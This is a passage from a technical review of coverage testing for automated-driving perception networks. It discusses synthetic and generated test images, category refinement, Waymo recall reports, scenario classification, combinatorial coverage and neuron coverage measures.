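Staging the scene on a test track lets the tester control who crosses, where and when. The ground truth is also easy to get, because the crew can measure the position of the dummy that stands in for a child. The weather is harder to arrange, and all the images share the same few backgrounds. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies on differences between simulation and reality, and mentions one in which researchers specified scenarios in simulation and then repeated matching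 ones with a real vehicle. For coverage, this suggests staging a small selection of the simulated scenarios, since staging all of them would defeat the purpose of simulating.

### From CARLA and image translation to diffusion models

Cheng and colleagues produced their images in 2018 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A plugin read the proposed scenario, set the weather, camera angle and ground truth, started the simulation and took a picture from the simulated car. CARLA could also return the picture as a segmentation mask. The group used pix2pixHD, an image-translation network from NVIDIA, to turn the mask into something closer to a photograph. Pix2pixHD is a conditional GAN, in which one network learns to generate images from masks while a second learns to distinguish those images from real ones.

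Simulators remain the most controllable source of images. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset made with CARLA, contains fog at three calibrated densities, which exactly fits a category with three values. But its first release has no annotations for pedestrians or two-wheelers, so a tester cannot use it to count the pedestrians a network misses in fog.

Many researchers now use diffusion models to make the images. These models start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by text, a mask or an existing image. Among the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 14 used diffusion to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, 12 used GANs, and six used neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded scene and shows it from new viewpoints.

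A tester can edit a real photograph with an instruction such as "make it foggy" instead of generating a whole scene. The street, the people and most of the ground truth then come from a real recording. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes this for rain, fog, night and snow. The edits sometimes added content that nobody had requested (hallucinations), which needed correcting.

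World models such as GAIA-1 and ReSim generate whole drives. This makes it harder to fill a chosen cell, because what happens in a drive depends partly on the vehicle under test. When Cui and colleagues repeated their WM-Cov experiment on other routes, 74 of 80 requests produced complete drives.

### Checking a generated image

A generator may not produce the requested scenario, so the tester has to label the generated image again, ideally with a method that doesn't use the request. An annotator who has just read "heavy rain at dusk" is more likely to see it in the image.

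A program then checks the new labels against the constraints. As with recordings, someone should look at each violation before deleting the image.

Ground-truth labels may not match what is visible in an image. An edit can erase a pedestrian who remains in the labels, so the network is marked wrong for missing someone who isn't in the picture. A simulator records where everyone is, but in dense fog its labels may include a person whom no camera could see. The tester needs a rule for how visible a person must be before the network is expected to detect them.

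*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) tested an automatic check for edits that change the meaning of a driving scene. Human judges assessed 36 pairs of images for each of three editing methods. The check wrongly accepted 3% of the edited images and wrongly discarded 18%. This is a sensible balance for coverage testing, since discarding a valid image wastes some computing time, but accepting an invalid one can make a cell count as covered when it isn't.

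Other automatic checks suit this purpose less well. Several classify an image as invalid if it is unlike the network's training data. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) found that validators of this kind agreed with human judges in at most 78% of cases. A more basic drawback is that they tend to reject the images the tester set out to make, because an image for an empty cell is often unlike the training data by design.

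Human ratings of realism are higher, at least for preselected images. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, raters scored 250 synthetic images mixed with 75 real ones, without knowing which were which. The synthetic images averaged 4.31 out of 5 for realism, modestly below the real ones, and 91.2% had median scores of at least 4 for both realism and plausibility. However, all 250 were variations on 29 scenes, so a coverage program that treats them as independent images overstates their variety.

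### Why invalid images collect among the failures

A small share of invalid images can become a much larger share of the reported failures. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to generate altered test images. People correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300, so nearly all the images still showed what they were supposed to. When people checked only images that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, had got wrong, they found 82.7% valid and 17.3% invalid.

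Both figures can be true of the same tool because a network usually gets a clear image right and is likely to get a spoiled one wrong, so spoiled images are more common among the failures than in the full set. If the same share applied to a driving test with 100 reported failures, about 17 would be faults of the generator. Checking a random sample would have made the problem look negligible, so a tester who has time to check only some of the images by hand should check all the failures, plus the images that cells depend on.

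### Whether synthetic images cause the same errors

An image can show the right scenario, obey every rule and have perfect labels, and still be easier or harder for the network than a photograph of the same scene. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a simulation that is too easy gives false confidence because failures that happen on the road never appear in it, while one that is too harsh or odd produces false alarms. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences that can affect transfer to real images, including texture, lighting, sensor characteristics and background complexity.

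Synthetic weather predicts performance in real weather better for some kinds of weather than for others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how various networks performed on artificially altered images and on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic results predict the real ones perfectly, up to a change of scale.

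| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow filter worked very well, although its images don't look much like real snow to a person. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. So we can't judge how good a test a filter provides from its appearance alone. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, because the average over all the filters correlates strongly with the real results. That average is useful for deciding which of two networks is generally more robust, but it's of little help to someone who has filled the fog cell with artificial fog and wants to know how the network will perform in real fog.

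Training experiments provide indirect evidence. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a network trained on clear images plus real night images scored 24.50 on real night scenes. Replacing the real night images with generated ones lowered the score to 21.34, slightly below the 21.53 reached with real rain images. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, and found that detectors trained only on CARLA data did poorly on real data. These results show that networks are sensitive to the difference between synthetic and real data, but testers need to know whether a finished network makes the same mistakes on both, which these experiments don't show.

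The tester needs matched pairs of images for that. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) paired 96 real images from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, with counterparts that had the same camera position. Ten versions of a diffusion generator produced the counterparts in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some of the drives. Three networks then processed the real and generated images, estimating the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

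With the basic generator, the drivable areas the network marked in the real and the generated image overlapped by only 38% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). The generator with the largest pixel errors, whose images the group regards as visual failures, had the highest overlap, at 58%. Because the generators imitated the look of a simulator, these results are little evidence of what a generator trained to imitate photographs could do. But they show that a tester can't judge how closely a network's outputs agree by looking at the images.

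Safaei and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on the same parts of the photograph and its synthetic version. Their program changes each image as little as it can to shift the network's output by a set amount, and records where the changes are. If they lie along the lane boundary in the photograph but in the sky in the synthetic version, the network may be using different features to produce the same output. In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), appearance and output matched comparatively well but the changed areas did not. The 15% isn't a general rate because it depends on how the group ranked its cases, and the areas identified also depend on the method used to find them. In 60 further pairs from scenes not used to train the image generators, agreement in output was almost uncorrelated with agreement in the changed areas.

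A coverage tester can begin with a simpler comparison of which real and synthetic images the network fails on. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in ten of 100 real images and in ten of their synthetic counterparts. If it misses the same ten pedestrians both times, the synthetic images reproduce its real failures. If only one pedestrian is missed in both sets, the overlap is no more than chance would produce (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). The synthetic test has then raised nine false alarms and overlooked nine real failures, even though the miss rates are identical.

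Only 132 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed compared simulation directly with reality. Of the 179 that proposed a way to narrow the gap between the two, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether it worked.

Testers can't compare real and synthetic images for the cells that matter most, because they generate images of a foggy night when they have no real ones. They can make the comparison for daytime fog and for clear nights, and hope that the agreement carries over to foggy nights, when fog scatters headlight beams in a way that neither comparison includes. A few real images from such a cell, staged or recorded, would be more useful for checking the generator than as additional tests.

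## When images of the same scenario give different results

Two photographs of a sunny day on a straight road can have the same labels in every category, yet a network may detect the car ahead in one and miss it in the other. When this happens, a few images cannot represent all the others in the scenario, although coverage testing assumes they can.

A tiny change to an image can make a detector miss a car. Suppose a much simplified detector multiplies each of the 921,600 numbers in a small colour image by a weight of plus or minus one millionth, adds up the products and reports a car if the total exceeds 0.5. Changing every number by one of its 256 levels, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces the total by about 0.92. This turns a clear detection at 1.2 into a miss at 0.28, although nobody can see the difference in the image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and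 shift the total by only about 0.001. Researchers have found similar patterns, called adversarial perturbations, for real networks, which consist of many such sums with other operations in between. Testers will rarely meet one by chance, so they need a program that searches for them.

A more ordinary cause is that the category list omits a condition. For example, snow on the road changes much of the image, but if the list covers only weather and road shape, a snow-covered road under a clear sky has the same labels as a dry one.

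### Believed equivalence

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat the equivalence of images in a scenario as a belief that experts hold until a test contradicts it. Their definition uses an evaluation function, evl, which looks at an input d and the network's output f(d) and returns a result, such as "correct" if the output matches the ground truth. C(d) is again the list of category values for d. The network demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set if, for any two tests d₁ and d₂ in the set,

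if C(d₁) = C(d₂), then evl(d₁, f(d₁)) = evl(d₂, f(d₂))

The definition only requires the results to be equal, so a network that misses every pedestrian at night still satisfies it for those scenarios.

A test set is also automatically consistent with the belief if no two tests belong to the same scenario. The 21 tests that PICT generated for the Bosch intersection are all in different scenarios, so they cannot contradict the belief, however erratic the network is. To check the belief, testers need several different images of the same scenario, which a compact covering set avoids.

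### The white truck in snow

Cheng and Yan's example is a detector for vehicles ahead, with images labeled by time of day (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle ahead (yes or no). They imagine that all the tests agree until someone records a white truck in heavy snow and the detector misses it. The truck has the same labels as vehicles the detector found.

They offer two responses. If the network is wrong, developers modify it until the new test gives the same result as the others in its class. If the network is right, the categories are too coarse, and testers refine them. Choosing one response makes sense when the correct output can vary within a class, but a detector that misses a truck is wrong however fine the categories are, so testers of perception networks will usually need both. Refining the categories alone only documents the failure, and if developers only repair the network,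 the next test set may again contain no snow. A repair also produces a different network, so testers have to rerun the old tests before relying on their results.

Refinement can split a value or add a category. For the truck, Cheng and Yan suggest splitting "vehicle ahead" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours, and adding a category for snow. Either change alone could still leave images with different results in the same class. If the list has colour but not snow, the missed white truck in snow is in the same class as a white truck on a dry road, which the detector finds. If it has snow but not colour, the missed truck is in the same class as a dark truck in snow, which the detector can also find. Testing the detector on images of the dry white truck and the dark truck in snow would show whether the colour, the snow or only the combination causes the miss.

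The paper proves that adding a category always removes the contradiction, because the definition gives the new test one value of the category and all the old tests the other. This guarantee is weak because the category need not be the cause of the different result. For example, "recorded on a Tuesday" would qualify if all the earlier images came from other days. Further images with the new value must give the same result before it is clear that the refinement has found the cause.

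### How refinement undoes full coverage

Suppose four images cover the four combinations of time of day and vehicle ahead, and none shows snow or a white vehicle. The truck appears in a fifth image, taken during the day.

- Adding snow as a yes-or-no category raises the number of pair cells from 4 to 12. The five images fill ten of them, so coverage drops from 100% to 83%. The empty cells are (night, snow) and (no vehicle, snow).
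- Splitting "vehicle ahead" by colour raises the number of cells to six. Only (night, white vehicle) is empty, which also gives 83%.

The network and the images are the same as before, and the lower figure is the more accurate one.

Cheng and Yan give upper limits for the number of tests. Full coverage of k categories at a time needs at most one test per cell. Restoring full coverage after one refinement needs at most (n choose k − 1) · vᵏ more tests, for n categories with at most v values each. For 50 two-valued categories covered in pairs, the limits are 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests initially and 50 × 4 = 200 more after a refinement.

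Both limits are very generous. Without constraints, the half-and-half construction covers all pairs of 50 yes-or-no categories with ten tests. If the truck image is then the only one with snow, full coverage can be restored with one more image that shows snow and has the opposite value to the truck image in each of the other 50 categories. Constraints may make that image impossible, but a few images would normally be enough. Relabelling is likely to take more work, since somebody has to check every existing image for snow.

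### A lane-keeping network cut into boxes

When the inputs are plain numbers, a program can refine the categories automatically. Cheng and Yan made each input a category that started with a single value covering the input's whole range. When two tests in the same class gave different results, the program split the range of one input in two.

To place the cut, the program moved the new test in small steps towards its nearest earlier tests until the result changed, and used the shortest distance it found. The aim was to leave some room around the new test, since a class containing a single point is useless. The program went through the inputs in a fixed order and accepted the first cut that left wide enough intervals. An exact method exists for a common type of network, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

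They tried this on a small lane-keeping network they had trained on public data from MathWorks. It takes six numbers and returns a steering angle, which the evaluation function sorts into five classes from strong left to strong right. The table gives the number of intervals for each input. The product of these numbers is the number of boxes, where a box is a combination of one interval per input.

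| Input | After 1,000 tests | After 1,000 tests, reverse order of inputs | After 80,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed | 28 | 1 | 41 |
| Rate of turning | 14 | 3 | 22 |
| Distance from lane centre | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Angle to the lane | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxes | 50,960 | 15,552 | 11,689,920 |

Even if each of the 80,000 tests fell into a different box, they would fill only about 0.7% of the 11.7 million boxes. The same intervals form only 5,123 pair cells, so the tests could in principle cover every pair cell and still leave more than 99% of the boxes empty.

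Cheng and Yan observe that the number of cuts grew slowly after 40,000 tests, because most new tests agreed with earlier ones. But the number of boxes rose from 6.9 million to 11.7 million over the second 40,000 tests. Some of the agreement was automatic, since a test that lands in an empty box cannot contradict an earlier one.

The intervals do not show which inputs matter most, because they depend on the order in which the program tries the inputs. Sideways speed had 28 intervals when tried first and was not cut at all when tried last. The number of cuts also does not measure how often the network is wrong. The program has to cut when the steering class changes, even if the network is right, and the class must change somewhere because a car has to steer left in some positions and right in others. Evaluating outputs as "correct" or "incorrect" instead would probably have led to far fewer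 cuts, as the network's accuracy was 99.8%.

An adaptive cruise control network gave similar results. After 10,000 tests, the car's speed had 307 intervals, the distance to the car ahead had 70, and the relative speed had five. These combine into 107,450 boxes, and the tests could occupy at most 9.3% of them.

Neither network processed images, and the automatic method is hard to apply to them. Each category would be the brightness of one pixel, and a tester couldn't use a cut such as "pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3" to decide what to photograph next. With camera images, a person still has to look at the contradicting pair and think of a category such as "snow".

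### Conditions that nobody listed

Failures on public roads give an idea of what lists of test categories leave out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has documented several in the reports that US manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for every safety recall, even if the remedy is a software update. These reports are Waymo's own account. They omit its test categories and generally leave the cause field empty, so we can only infer what a category list would have needed.

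Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, which is not allowed, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Nobody was injured, and Waymo began to deploy a fix nine days later.

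According to the report, the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The report does not mention missed detection, so a perception test with this pickup might have passed, with a correct box around it, even though a category list could easily lack a value for vehicles towed at an angle. The gap was in the prediction tests, which needed to include a towed vehicle that does not follow directly behind the one pulling it.

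Perception also worked in the flooding case in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. For the whole vehicle, the critical combination was (flooded lane, higher-speed road). As an interim remedy, Waymo added weather-related controls and changed its maps to exclude times and places with a high risk of such flooding. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is a third response to a contradicting test, alongside repair and refinement.

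The same scenario can give different results when the software changes. Waymo clearly knew about school buses, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. This behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Adding a new label value would not have revealed the problem without new tests, because a coverage figure depends only on the labels and stays the same when the software changes.

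Waymo finished installing its remedy in November 2025, but NHTSA doubts it was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after that. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The investigation, which NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles.

In a collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, four conditions had to coincide. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists them:

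- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep away.

This looks like a missing combination of conditions, and testing every pair or triple would not have guaranteed that it was covered. Eight tests can cover every triple of four yes-or-no conditions without including the case in which all four hold. An ordinary list of driving conditions could not express this combination, because it involves the map, the planned path and the perception system's own output. Perception contributed to the collision, but the network could have passed an image test that checked only whether it detected the pole.

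Chains and gates are the closest example of a value missing from the list. A list with only "obstacle present" would put obstacles that hang across a road in the same class as cars and pedestrians, though they are very different. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions with such barriers that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo reported. It attributes them to either how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't specify which applied to each collision. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA began its inquiry, so the condition was no longer missing from the list by then.

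Published checklists, including the six layers from PEGASUS, cover roadworks, so a missing category probably doesn't explain Waymo's trouble with them. A single value "roadworks" may well be too coarse. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into a construction zone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to not recognising the zone, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Images of a closure sign and of a line of cones test different things, and neither tests how the planner ranks hazards.

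Waymo updated the software in June, and in November it issued another recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The article does not establish whether the June update failed or the cars encountered new kinds of closures.

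### Describing relations and change over time

The other recall in November involved a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car was following the officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the filing, the officer had stopped the car, cross-traffic blocked the car's view, and the car moved off when the junction looked clear.

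This failure appears only across a sequence of images. While the officer is hidden, "no officer visible" is the correct output, and the system has to remember the earlier signal. A list of values for still images cannot describe this situation, and it cannot easily state which vehicle is towing which.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues classify stretches of driving instead of images. They define each feature by a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and duration. For example, a vehicle is driving through a junction if its road is part of one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. To detect a lane change, the formula stores the lane at the start and checks whether the vehicle is ever in a different one. The same kind of formula could express "an officer signals stop and is later hidden before signalling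 go", but someone would have to think of that case first.

The features form a tree in which some branches exclude each other and others are optional, which builds simple constraints into the list. Suppose any road can have oncoming traffic and a crossing pedestrian, but only a multi-lane road can have a lane change. The tree then has 4 single-lane classes and 8 multi-lane classes, or 12 in total. Four independent yes-or-no categories would give 16, because they would include the four classes with a lane change on a single-lane road that the tree excludes.

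The group simulated 100 drives of five minutes each in CARLA and treated every vehicle in turn as the one under test. This gave 113,767 segments, or about 1,104 hours of driving. The share of classes that occurred depended heavily on how much of the tree the group used.

| Features included | Classes that occurred |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
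| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

With the full tree, 3,702 classes never occurred. More driving of the same kind would produce them only slowly, because 15 classes already accounted for three quarters of the segments when these were classified by the combination of roads, signs and road users. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One was a yield sign with dense traffic; the three maps had only one junction with such a sign, on a small side road. Another was overtaking with a lane change, which is common on real roads, so a tester should check both the simulated drivers and the definitions of the two features.

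The 26% is a share of an upper limit on the number of classes, since the group did not check whether the formulas in each class can all be true at once. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object. In real recordings, the classification would depend on a perception system, and any object the system missed would also be missing from the description.

Graphs are better suited to relations among a varying number of vehicles. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each road user as a node, with links recording who is ahead, behind, alongside or oncoming. Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs of typical situations, such as a vehicle with one ahead and one alongside, and used a program to search for these patterns in the graphs of whole scenes. The general search problem is NP-hard, but the search is practical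 here because the graphs are small.

The researchers compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of real drives in six US cities, with 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a simulator. A cut-out at a junction, in which the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%). These comparisons are useful for choosing which situations to simulate next. The paper's figures for pairs of situations are harder to use because they include overtaking and merging, which are not among the 18 patterns the paper defines.

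The patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes overall, so many road users fitted none of them. To find gaps without drawing patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network that turns each graph into a list of 192 numbers, placing similar scenes close together. A region with many real scenes and no simulated ones would indicate a gap. They illustrate this method mainly with visual examples and give no coverage figure for it.

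Most of their analysis uses graphs of single moments, but they describe an extension that gives each link a time. A cut-in then appears as a link that changes from "alongside" to "ahead". For the towed pickup, a tester could add a link for towing and use the graph's existing record of all the lanes a vehicle occupies. For the officer, the tester would need a "hidden by" link and a sequence of moments. These additions would not help with the white truck, because the graph doesn't record colour or snow, so the scene would have the same graph as one with a dark truck on a dry road.

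## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A test image can fill an empty cell without revealing a fault. Cheng and colleagues reported that six new images completed the pair coverage for their car detector, but not whether the detector missed a car in any of them. Gladisch and colleagues reported coverage and the number of tests, but no detection results. To find out whether coverage helps, testers have to run the network on images chosen for coverage and on the same number of images chosen another way, then compare the errors they find.

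Two experiments come close to such a comparison, though both tested driving planners rather than perception networks. In the ComOpT tests of Apollo, most drives from the covering set had some problem, but the figures don't show how the same number of random drives would have done. In the WM-Cov experiment, the selection with the highest coverage contained far fewer valid failures than the one with the highest risk, but choosing by risk has an obvious advantage when the score is the number of failures.

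### The argument from conventional software

Most software faults need only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo showed this in 2004, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022). *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) puts the usual number at two, three or four.

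Suppose a headlight control program crashes whenever fog and high beam coincide, whatever the road type or time of day. A test set that covers every pair of conditions must include that combination, so it will find the fault. If no fault needs more than three conditions, covering all triples finds every fault that the categories can express.

This reasoning only works if the list includes the critical conditions and every test that combines them fails. Neither assumption is safe for a trained network. A detector may miss a truck because the truck is white, and the list may have no category for colour. A detector that performs poorly on rainy nights may still miss only one pedestrian in ten, in which case a single rainy-night image with one pedestrian has a 90% chance of revealing no failure. Cody and colleagues also doubt that testing each combination once is enough for machine learning.

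### Covering sets compared with other selections

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) compared covering sets with other selections of the same size. It tested vision-language models that answer questions about photographs, so its results are only indirect evidence about driving.

They altered each photograph in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways, such as typing errors or extra spaces. Each alteration had four strengths, giving 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400 on four models for each of 1,500 questions. Because they knew the result of every combination, they could calculate what any smaller set of tests would have found.

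The calculation covers questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and after each alteration alone, but wrongly after at least one combination of alterations. For example, Qwen2.5-VL passed all the single-alteration tests on 540 questions but failed at least one combination on 155 of them. The table shows the share of such questions that 25 tests per question would reveal.

| Model | Random | Covering all pairs (average of 64 sets) | Strongest alterations first | Order learned from other models' failures |
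|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The covering sets beat random selection for all four models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Part of this lead may come from how Wan and Wang handled duplicates. About 42% of the inputs in their library were identical to another input for the same question, for instance because the typing errors had left a short question unchanged. The calculation skipped duplicates and replaced them with the strongest remaining combinations, so the covering sets gained some strong alterations.

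The order that starts with the 25 full-strength combinations revealed more failures than even the best of the 64 covering sets. Yet those 25 combinations cover only 46 of the 121 possible pairs of values (38%) for the types and strengths of the two alterations. Results also varied among the covering sets, although each was designed to cover all the pairs. For Qwen2.5-VL, they revealed between 41% and 61% of the affected questions.

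Wan and Wang explain that the failures occur at particular combinations of all four factors, which a set that covers pairs may not include. A combination that fails for one question also usually works for the others, unlike the combination of fog and high beam in the headlight program. For the two Qwen models, more than a quarter of the questions that passed the single tests failed under some combination, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests on those questions failed.

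The order in the last column came from the failures of the other three models on different photographs. An order learned from a model's own failures on different photographs did about as well, except for BLIP-2, where it revealed 70% instead of 66%. A team testing perception networks could begin with the combinations that caused errors in earlier versions. This mainly helps teams that already have extensive results, since collecting the other models' results would take at least 327,000 model calls.

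The strongest-first order is harder to transfer to driving because road layout, unlike rain and fog, has no strongest value. All four models were fairly small, and the alterations were artificial. Random errors in the models' answers are unlikely to explain the results, because about 90% of the Qwen models' failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the same tests.

### Combinations missing from the training data

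A network's weaknesses depend on what it has learned, so a tester may want to know which conditions on the road were absent from its training. Set-difference coverage measures this. In the notation of Cody and colleagues, D_T is the set of cells in the new data and D_S the set of cells in the training data:

share of new cells = |D_T \ D_S| / |D_T|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". If recordings from the road fill 300 pair cells and the training images lack 12 of them, the share is 4%. A lower share is better. The calculation only counts cells that occur in the recordings, so it needs no constraints, but it also cannot reveal a combination missing from both sets.

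Cody and colleagues tested the measure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the writing is, and a region in a learned representation of the images. They calculated the share of missing pairs in both directions.

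| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that training lacked | Pairs in training that the rotated images lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of new pairs, which a tester would naturally watch, hardly changed while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Accuracy instead tracked the share of training pairs that no longer occurred. With only six data points from one kind of change, this doesn't show that the same relation would hold for fog or darkness.

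The results for individual images are better evidence, because they compare images with the same rotation. At 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 51% of the images with at least one new pair and 76% of the others. It was also less accurate on images with new pairs at every other angle. But only 375 of the 10,000 images at 30 degrees had a new pair, and they account for about 184 of roughly 2,500 errors. The other 93% of the errors occurred in images whose pairs had all appeared in training. Images with new pairs are therefore a good place to start looking for errors, but a tester who checked only those images would miss most of the errors.

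Cody and colleagues also trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on rotations of 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set reduced the number of images with new pairs from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. On the remaining images, the second network was 85% accurate and the first was 75% accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the second network had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000, and they included digits at one of the test angles.

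### Cells in a learned representation

The fourth factor in the MNIST experiment came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the image from them. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a latent space, where similar images tend to lie close together. Cody and colleagues compressed each image into 32 numbers, reduced these to the two directions in which the images varied most, and divided the resulting square into 25 equal regions.

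Without these regions, coverage had no correlation with error. Rotating a digit does not change which digit it is or whether it has a loop, and does not change its density much, so the learned representation reflected the rotation when the other factors did not. For a driving camera, it might similarly reflect a dirty lens that nobody had put on the category list.

However, the regions aren't labelled with conditions such as "wet road at night", so a tester can't tell a camera crew what to film until somebody has looked at the images in and around a region and guessed what they have in common. It is also hard to tell whether an empty region is a gap in the data or one that no real image could fall into, and testers can't settle this by writing a constraint in terms of weather or lanes. The regions also change if developers retrain the autoencoder.

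Cody and Freeman tried to make such representations more useful with metric learning, which moves items of different classes further apart. They used six tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and no images. They divided each dimension into up to five ranges. They then split the test items into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from each group. In ten of 18 cases, a learned representation distinguished the two groups better than the original data did. In five there was no significant difference, and in three, all involving rice, the original data did better.

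This is weak evidence that the measure predicts errors. For each case, Cody and Freeman counted the best of three learning methods, and all three had used the correct classes of the test items. A small group also lacks more of the training combinations because it is small, and the paper describes no correction for this. If a classifier is 90% accurate, the group of items it gets wrong is one ninth the size of the group it gets right. The two groups hardly differed for only one classifier and dataset, where accuracy was 48% and the groups were therefore almost equal in size.

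### Neuron coverage

Other researchers measure coverage inside the network. A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into an output called its activation. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold for at least one image / all neurons

The idea comes from statement coverage, the share of a program's instructions that its tests execute. If no test executes an instruction, the tests can't find a fault in it. But Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that every test uses almost every neuron of a network, and only the activations differ between tests.

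Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. With the 10,000 standard MNIST test images, Usman and colleagues measured 100% coverage of a small network at a threshold of 0, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that coverage of a 54-layer network fell from 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 to 20% at 0.9. Very similar images can also produce high coverage. At a threshold of 0, Usman and colleagues reached 100% coverage of one network with 800 images of a single digit.

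Early evaluations added adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, to a test set and found that coverage rose. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this proves little, because adding ordinary images raised coverage slightly more. Its finer coverage measure divides each neuron's range of activations into 1,000 sections and counts those the tests reach. Coverage was 58.5% with 5,000 ordinary images, 63.8% after adding 5,000 adversarial images, and 64.5% after adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead.

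They then compared only test sets of equal size. For each of nine pairs of a network and a dataset, they drew 500 sets of 1,000 unaltered inputs and calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of errors. None of the seven coverage measures reached a correlation of 0.4 on any pair. For the two networks that predict a steering angle from camera images, every correlation was between −0.06 and 0.10.

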